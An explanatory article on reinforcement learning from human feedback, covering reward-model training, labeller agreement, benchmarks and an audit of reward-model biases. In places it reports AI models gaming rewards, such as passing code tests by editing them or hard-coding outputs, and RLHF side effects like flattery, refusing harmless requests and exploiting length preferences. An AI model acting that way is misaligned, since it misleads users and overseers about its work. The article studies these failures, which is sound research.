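# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a separate training stage: how it works, its side effects and how it fails

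## What RLHF is and where it sits in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. They apply RLHF late in training, to a model that already writes fluent text. The method became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

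### What a base model does

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the token which really came next gets more probability than before. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

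L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

with the sum running over every position. Truth, usefulness and the reader's wishes appear nowhere in it, except so far as they help to predict text. The scale is very large. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, gives a figure of 23.8 trillion tokens in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The product of this stage is a base model. To use one, you supply some text, draw a next token from the model's probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example that starts with the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, continues with the right name, George W. Bush. Its output then covers the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, John McCain, a deadline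 in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, and ends by noting that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, produces two sentences stating that Bush was president and that he served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009.

The name was available to both models. The base model isn't malfunctioning, either; a stretch of web page with some stray calendar trivia in it is a perfectly good guess at how such a text might continue. A direct question can fare just as badly. Given "What is the capital of France?", Lambert notes, a base model might continue with a question about Germany and then one about Italy. (The Tülu answer is the work of several kinds of training together, so the pair shows what happens after pretraining as a whole and can't be credited to RLHF alone.)

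### Examples, comparisons and checks

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Most of it uses one of three methods, which are easiest to tell apart by what the model learns from in each.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict good example answers to requests token by token, with the same loss L as in pretraining. In 2022 the writer of these answers was usually a person, but now it is more often another model. The trainer computes the loss only on the answer, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. SFT also makes smaller updates than pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model that Lambert uses as his example, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Every example follows a fixed layout in which special markers show where the user's turn stops and the assistant's starts. After enough examples, the marker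 that opens the assistant's turn reliably prompts an answer.

RLHF learns from comparisons of whole responses. The language model, called the policy in the reinforcement-learning literature, writes a complete response. The reward model gives the response a single score, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. In a textbook problem such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it acts again, collecting reward at each step. In standard RLHF, the prompt is the entire situation and the response is a single action, however many tokens it contains. Some closely related methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

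Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on results that a program can check, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or a suite of software tests, so there is no need to predict what people would prefer. However, a model can pass a test suite without solving the problem, by editing the tests or writing the expected outputs into its code. Reflection had a judge model inspect the solutions that passed and withdrew credit from any it flagged as cheating.

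In Lambert's rough division, SFT teaches the model the question-and-answer format, RLHF teaches it style and preferences that are hard to quantify (with a smaller gain in capability), and RLVR improves its performance on tasks whose answers can be checked.

### What a judgement can teach that an example cannot

Comparisons are useful, even though people could write better examples instead, because they capture preferences that are hard to state as rules. In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and some rest. Neither contains an error, so no program could grade them. Few people could write down the rule that separates the two replies, but most could say which they would rather receive.

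If a developer adds the warmer reply to the SFT data, the loss gives every token the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish what made the reply good, such as a sympathetic opening, from the writer's incidental phrasing. RLHF instead uses a score for the whole response. Across many responses to many prompts, incidental phrasing appears in both good and bad answers, so its effect roughly cancels out, while training reinforces what the good answers have in common.

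Training on examples also gives the policy no direct signal that a particular response is bad. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated token and slightly lowers that of every alternative, whether nearly as good or terrible. In RLHF, people compare responses, so training can ​penalise the worse one. If the policy tends to lecture users and people keep marking the lectures down, the update pushes the policy away from lecturing specifically. The policy usually wrote those responses itself, so the feedback corrects errors it actually makes, whereas someone writing an example could only guess at them. Lambert offers this negative feedback, together with judging whole responses, as an intuition for why the research he reviews finds that RLHF generalises across domains far better than SFT.

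RLHF takes much more computation, data and time than SFT, and the reward model's score only approximates what people want. If people tend to prefer the longer of two answers, the reward model will learn that preference and the policy will exploit it. The side effects of RLHF are traits that training rewarded although nobody asked for them. They include needless length, heavy formatting, refusals of harmless requests, agreement with the user and a loss of variety.

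RLHF also needs a decent starting point, which is the practical reason SFT usually comes before it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy sometimes does. Reflection ran into this problem when training Beam to decline factual questions the model couldn't answer. The starting model hardly ever declined, so there was almost nothing to reward. The engineers had to build a small SFT set, two thirds of it abstentions, before they could use reinforcement learning.

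### From Atari games to InstructGPT

The idea came out of work on game-playing and simulated robots. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions one by one, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published the paper that most later work builds on. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip looked better. They trained a reward predictor on these choices while training the agent to maximise the predictor's output. Agents learned to play many of the games competitively without access to the score.

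Daniel Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Much of the current vocabulary dates from that paper, including "reward model" and "KL divergence" as the measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries, whose quality is easier to recognise than to define. Other groups then tried it for answering questions with a web browser, citing evidence and holding open dialogue.

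OpenAI's InstructGPT, in 2022, widened the task to more or less anything people typed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose judgements did not always agree, and took many of its prompts from customers of its programming interface. It then trained GPT-3 in three steps, for which Lambert gives these sizes:

1. SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people.
2. Training a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts.
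3. Reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

These numbers are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but labellers preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, plus or minus three points.

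That 85% reflects the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, because GPT-3 was a base model. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, one containing worked examples of following instructions, the figure dropped to 71%. GPT-3 could evidently already do some of what the labellers liked, with no change to its weights. InstructGPT also scored lower than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks. Still, 71% is a clear preference, and ChatGPT followed within the year, trained by the same methods with slight differences in how OpenAI collected the data.

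### The stage in late 2026

Those three steps were the accepted recipe when ChatGPT came out, but that soon changed. Tülu 3, in late 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, then added a short third stage on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, which its makers named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released a few months later, relied mainly on that newer stage. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until performance levelled off, returned to SFT with about 800,000 samples, and used preference reward models only in a final mixed round to refine the result. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. The share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning has grown quickly since, and Lambert expects it to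 keep growing.

In 2026 many laboratories stopped training one model through every stage in turn. They now train several specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and merge them by on-policy distillation. A student model writes the responses, and at each token it learns to bring its probabilities closer to those of a specialist acting as teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merged more than ten teachers this way. *Motif 3* (2026) merged seven and switched off the programmatic rewards during the merge.

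Developers differ in which training stages they use and in what order. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then distillation from the larger Muse Spark, and then reinforcement learning that combines RLHF reward models with programmatic checks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models of different sizes. Three get SFT after reinforcement learning, two get SFT without reinforcement learning, and the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, has no SFT stage.

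Reflection's account of Beam is unusually specific about where human preference enters training. Reflection trained two teachers from the same copy of the model. The agentic teacher learned reasoning, coding and tool use from a pool of nearly a million tasks with checkable results. The alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, most of which a program can't check. For helpfulness in open-ended conversation, Reflection used what it describes as an approach similar to RLHF. Every two weeks, people rated and compared fresh responses to 200–300 prompts. Reflection used their judgements to calibrate a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and judges them. People had to stay involved because their priorities shifted from coverage of the request towards focus as the model improved.

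In the merge, only the alignment teacher supervised conversation, safety, the model's identity and admitting ignorance, while only the agentic teacher supervised mathematics, science, code and search. The two split instruction following and long documents evenly. Human raters preferred the finished model to GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight competitor, in 56.3% of comparisons. The lead is modest, but it almost exactly matches what Reflection's automated evaluation had predicted, which is good evidence that the calibration worked.

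The "human feedback" in the name has become less direct. In InstructGPT, the reward model trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons and only gave scores. In Beam, a modest stream of human labels keeps a model judge accurate. DeepSeek went further for *DeepSeek-V4* and dropped the conventional reward model. The model being trained also acts as the judge, using written rubrics. The same reinforcement learning improves its judging, with only a minimal set of human annotations.

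All of this comes from labs that publish their models' weights. Lambert points out that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. He says ChatGPT and Claude are among the models that now go through many rounds of training. Outsiders can't tell how much of that training is RLHF in the 2022 sense.

The new arrangement makes it harder to tell what RLHF adds to a model that is also getting SFT and RLVR, and to separate its side effects from the model's existing abilities and inclinations. With the 2022 recipe, you could at least compare the model before and after step three. The released Beam model never trained against a reward model. It learned from the alignment teacher's probabilities, and could have picked up any habit the reward model had encouraged in the teacher. Similarly, before Muse Glimmer's own reinforcement learning began, it already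 had responses from Muse Spark's RLHF runs.

The second problem looks tractable, at least where a laboratory keeps its intermediate models. Before reinforcement learning started, Reflection's engineers could forecast whether a given bad habit would spread or die out by scoring a few dozen groups of responses. They based the forecast on how common the habit already was after SFT and how strongly the reward favoured it.

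## Collecting comparisons and training the reward model

A reward model learns from records that each contain a prompt, two or more responses, and a label showing which response someone preferred. During reinforcement learning, the policy gets no other information about what people want, so the outcome depends heavily on developers' earlier decisions about where the prompts come from, which model writes the responses, who compares them, and what instructions those people follow.

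### Prompts and responses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered the prompts for InstructGPT. Most came from customers trying an earlier version of the model in a web interface. In the reward-model data, 45.6% of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered out personal details. They also split the data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Customers had rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3, so labellers had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT models.

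The responses should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because the reward model will have to score that model's output. Researchers call such data "on-policy", though Lambert notes that they use the term loosely here, to mean responses from the current family of models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that differed only in where the response pairs came from, and used a stronger reward model to label the pairs. The model trained only on the initial policy's responses ranked 66.0% of that policy's pairs correctly, and 63.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, an open dataset of other models' responses. The model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's. Testing on UltraFeedback alone would therefore have favored the model that was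 worse at ranking the policy's own responses.

Comparisons also become outdated as the policy trains, because its writing changes. Developers therefore collect them in rounds. Meta collected 14 rounds for Llama 2.

The "chosen" response in a comparison is only the better of the two, and both may be bad. The reward model can still learn from a pair of wrong answers if one is less wrong than the other.

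### The labelling screen and the instructions

In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the labeller chats with a model, sees two replies and marks a preference on an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B. The scale has no midpoint, so the labeller can't mark a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, does allow ties. Before training, developers usually reduce each rating to which reply the labeller preferred.

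OpenAI had its labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at once. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a labeller who reads the prompt once produces 6 pairs from four responses or 36 from nine. Many of these pairs share a response, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and took less compute, because the model then had to process each response only once.

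Labellers can instead rate each response separately, say from 1 to 5. Ratings can show that both responses are poor, which a ranking can't, but labellers must mean the same thing by a 4. Developers can turn ratings into pairs afterwards. One set of pairs built from the UltraFeedback dataset matches the top-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings as extra information.

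OpenAI chose its contractors partly by a screening test, which assessed their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their skill at spotting harmful outputs. It gave them written instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The instructions ranked conflicting goals differently for training and evaluation. When labelling data for the reward model, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even for potentially harmful requests. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about. The researchers also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guesswork about how someone would use it. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class.

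Collecting comparisons is expensive. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, as weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer uses the early batches to calibrate the instructions and discards more of their data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead and can't easily postpone, so a team whose training pipeline isn't ready by then has to keep buying comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. Many newcomers skip human data altogether. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

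### How often labellers agree, and what else they reward

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on an earlier summarisation project. A second group of contractors from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

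Disagreement among labellers limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. A perfect model would always pick the response that most labellers prefer. If labellers disagreed equally often on every pair, a 73% agreement rate would mean that the popular response won about 84% of individual votes, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, the perfect model would match only about 73% of votes. OpenAI's reward models matched 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they had trained on. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether that is close to perfect or more than ten points short.

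Labellers' shared preferences also reflect things other than quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people preferred more assertive responses. Assertive wording also distorted their judgement of errors, and overall preference scores underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reported preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures a wider range of traits in three sets of human preferences: MultiPref, PRISM and general chatbot-arena votes. A trait's score is positive if the choices encourage it and negative if they discourage it. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in the arena votes. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref but only 0.01 in PRISM. Politeness helped in both of those datasets but made no difference in the arena. Arena voters also showed almost no preference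 for less harmful responses. The preference for length therefore looks fairly general, while several others depend on who is choosing and in what setting. So does the preference for being agreed with, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found in two human datasets and often found reversed in a third.

Verbosity and formatting are easy to measure, but Lambert worries more about habits that nobody would think to mention in the labelling instructions, such as judging a response by its first few words.

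### Hired labellers, users and AI judges

Hired labellers can follow long instructions, and a developer can question and retrain them. But they are judging answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a labeller may misunderstand what the prompt's writer wanted.

Users don't have that problem, and they cost nothing. Some chat services occasionally show two responses and ask which is better, which yields an ordinary comparison, though the two can be so alike that the choice is mostly noise. Far more often, a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response. The standard loss requires a pair of responses, so developers need a method that works with labels on single responses, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). Nobody has screened the users or given them guidelines, so they may approve whatever pleases them at that moment. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew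 an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering after training that included thumbs data. Lambert relays a related question from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should ever judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce flattery, but it makes long conversations hard to label, since someone has to keep the conversation going.

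AI judges apply written principles or a rubric to the responses quickly and cheaply, and much of the open data already comes from them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a verbal tic in research papers, lists UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture as labelled by GPT-4-class judges, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 as labelled by human raters. The mix of human and AI labels used for the latest commercial models isn't public.

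An AI judge's preferences may differ from people's. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V rated responses about images. Among pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 15%, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. Human labellers had favoured assertive responses. This is one dataset with an old judge, so newer judges may not lean the same way, but replacing people with a model doesn't guarantee neutral labels. Rubrics can also cause mistakes. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges that used rubrics and sorted their mistakes by type, with a separate category for those the rubric hadn't caused.

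For some requests, the developer can build a comparison without a judge. To teach a model to follow exact instructions, Lambert suggests asking it for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asking again without that condition. The developer pairs both poems with the prompt that includes the condition, marking the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one.

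### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the scores of two responses A and B fix the probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

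−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time. Solving σ(z) = 0.73 gives z = log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so A's score should lead B's by about 1. (The resemblance to InstructGPT's agreement rate is a coincidence. That figure measures how often two labellers agree, and this one measures how often a particular response wins.)

In a record where A won, the loss is 0.693 if the reward model gives A no lead, 0.313 if it gives A a lead of 1, and 0.049 if the lead is 3. Training on such records alone would keep increasing the lead. But B won in 27% of the records, where the loss is 1.313 at a lead of 1 and 3.049 at a lead of 3. Averaged over all the records, the loss is 0.69 with no lead, 0.58 with a lead of 1 and 0.86 with a lead of 3. The minimum is at a lead of about 1, where the model's predicted chance of A winning matches the 73% of records that A won. Labellers'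 disagreements are useful because they keep the model from treating a modest advantage as an overwhelming one.

Most real pairs get only one label, so the reward model has to learn these proportions from many similar pairs. If it trains for too long, it can memorise individual choices, widening the gap between the two scores in each pair without limit. The usual precaution is to train for a single pass over the data, but this may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models with different settings, and 8 of their 18 best were trained for two passes.

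The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer converts an internal list of numbers, the hidden state, into a probability for every token. OpenAI replaced that layer in its SFT model with a scalar head, which outputs a single number, r. In its simplest form, the head computes r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a learned list of weights and b is a constant. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a reward model at the larger size was sometimes unstable.

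The loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and so does adding a different number for each prompt. So if a poem scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 2, the poem isn't necessarily the better response. OpenAI chose a zero point by convention, shifting all the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

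This freedom does no harm in the usual form of reinforcement learning, since adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt favours none of them. But the size of the gaps between scores matters. The KL coefficient β sets the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different policies.

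### Labellers with different tastes

Giving each response one score assumes that the labellers share one taste. Suppose 73% of them always prefer a brief answer and 27% always prefer a detailed one. The reward model learns to score the brief answer 1 point higher. It would learn the same gap if every labeller were torn and chose the brief answer 73% of the time. A policy that always writes briefly would suit torn labellers reasonably well, but with two camps it gives 27% of people an answer they don't want every time. The scores also lose how strongly people feel, so a majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority that cares very much.

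A group's preferences can also be impossible to represent with scores. Suppose a group is split equally among people who rank three responses A, B, C, people who rank them B, C, A, and people who rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair. The reward model then rates the responses as equally good, even though everyone in the group has firm preferences among them.

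Ouyang and colleagues tested for this in a limited way. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. The small drop suggests that these contractors had much in common, but they all worked for the same client under the same instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the scores would fit the public, and the researchers describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group of people. To learn more, a developer has to record which labeller made each choice and check the reward model's accuracy separately for each kind of labeller.

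### What ranking accuracy can tell you

The basic check on a reward model is how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Public benchmarks do this on a larger scale, with pairs whose correct order is known. RewardBench, the first widely used one, became a poor guide as models improved. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores among the top reward models correlated with worse results after RLHF.

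RewardBench 2 is a harder successor. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. For most prompts the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The prompts fall into six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts): preferring an accurate response to ones with errors, some of them subtle and deliberate.
- Precise instruction following (160): spotting whether a response obeys a condition such as "Answer without the letter u".
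- Mathematics (183): preferring a correct solution.
- Safety (450): telling when a response should comply and when it should refuse.
- Focus (495): preferring an answer to the question asked over one that has drifted off it.
- Ties (102): handling questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

In Ties, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might push the policy more strongly toward always giving one right answer, such as "red", than toward being correct.

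The top model in the results Malik and colleagues published was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 84.1% overall. It scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges did respectably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.5%, and on mathematics it beat the Skywork model by 12 points. (The benchmark isn't wholly independent of AI judges, since two language models had to agree before a response in the Factuality domain counted as accurate.)

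A high benchmark score is more useful for some purposes than others. One use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, choosing among 16 responses per prompt on seven standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the average test result.

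Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a policy against each of 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The benchmark could identify very bad reward models, but models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy. These had all started from Meta's own finished version of Llama 3.1, whereas the policy was Tülu 3 after SFT. Both descend from the same base model, but that wasn't close enough. The paper's advice is to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to your own model rather than download the top scorer.

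Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are, and specifically on how far apart they are for responses the policy is likely to write. Roughly speaking, each update makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. If the policy's typical responses score 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the order may be perfect, but the updates are tiny. The quantity that matters is the reward variance,

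Var[r] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. That holds for the proxy reward, which is the score being optimised, and for the gold reward, the quality it stands in for.

They then tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong reward model serving as the gold reward. They compared reward models trained on different mixtures of pairs with one that ranked every pair exactly as the gold reward did but gave scores that were closer together. All scores were put on a common scale so that bigger numbers alone gave no advantage. The model with the perfect ranking had a variance of 0.111, against 0.630 for the reward model trained on the policy's own responses, and it improved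 the policy much more slowly. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on a learned reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256.

After one pass, the correlation between variance and improvement in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses was −0.28, which was negative partly because the experiment included a reward model designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy still mattered in a second experiment with four public reward models. The one with the highest variance was also the least accurate, and the policy trained with it gained the most on that model's own score but was not the best policy.

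Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between them without changing their order doesn't affect which response it picks. This would explain why a ranking benchmark predicts results much better for best-of-n than for PPO. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can identify the best one for every policy.

A reward model can also be accurate on a benchmark and still score text outside it badly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that the same top-ranked Skywork model can give meaningless text higher scores than GPT-5's answers.

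### An audit of five reward models

A developer who wants to know whether a reward model has a particular bias has to test for it directly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent example, covering five public reward models. One was a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small network. The other four were close to the state of the art: three from the Skywork V2 family, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The basic method was to change one feature of a response, hold its correctness fixed and see whether the ranking changed.

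To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without this bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer to a factual or reasoning question. A reward model may reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, but it should still prefer a hedged correct answer to a wrong one. To test the effect of agreeing with the user, they added the user's guess to the question and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the guess.

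| Reward model | Prefers correct to wrong, normal length | Prefers correct to wrong, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
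| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at all when their lengths were similar, and it appeared accurate only because the padded answers happened to be correct. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and padding a correct answer often lowered its score below that of a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. But the evidence for a length penalty comes from mathematics, where extra words add little. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, all five models still tended to score longer responses higher, perhaps because those responses were often better.

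Hedging lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the models also usually scored the blunt one above the hedged one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. Scores like these reward a policy for sounding confident. The audit also found a bias related to the order of options. The newer models tended to do better when the correct option was listed first, and DeBERTa when it was listed last.

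The researchers then tried to remove each bias without retraining. They collected the hidden states for responses with the feature and for matching responses without it, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction p in the space of hidden states that roughly represents "padded" or "hedged". Before the scalar head computed the score, they removed the part of the hidden state h that lies along p, replacing h with h − (p·h)p.

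This worked well for length and hedging. Deleting the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on normal ones. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed, and DeBERTa, which can't do the task, fell back to chance. The hedging penalty shrank to within four points of zero for all five models. On one test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the blunt version of a correct answer above the hedged version more than 98% of the time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 34% when it couldn't. The model apparently had some information about its own reliability, which a uniform penalty on hedging had masked. The order bias also shrank, but less consistently.

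Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The formal test was rather lenient, since it allowed a loss of five points, as large as the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. In a best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

This treatment didn't work for agreement with the user. The reward models seem to represent agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong in much the same way, so deleting the direction tends to remove both. The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics. It sided with users who were right less often on questions it had got wrong by itself, down from 96% to 28%, and gave in to users who were wrong more often, up from 76% to 89%.

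The other persistent bias is for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers suspect that the reward models learned this from training data containing a lot of certain models' writing. This bias could also partly explain why a reward model works better with a policy of its own lineage.

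Even a correction that passes all these tests may not have removed the problem. In their follow-up paper, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. This is because the policy, once it starts training, writes responses unlike those in the test set, and the reward model's remaining errors will show up in those new responses. In their own experiment, a length penalty during reinforcement learning made answers shorter but also more overconfident. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two different policies, by best-of-n or by training, and tracking the responses' length, confidence and agreement with the user, along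 with correctness.

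## Optimising the language model against the reward model

The developer trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Maximising the score alone would be risky, because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. The usual objective therefore also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before RLHF began (normally the SFT model).

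### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's own responses y. The KL divergence from the reference model π_ref is also an average over those responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

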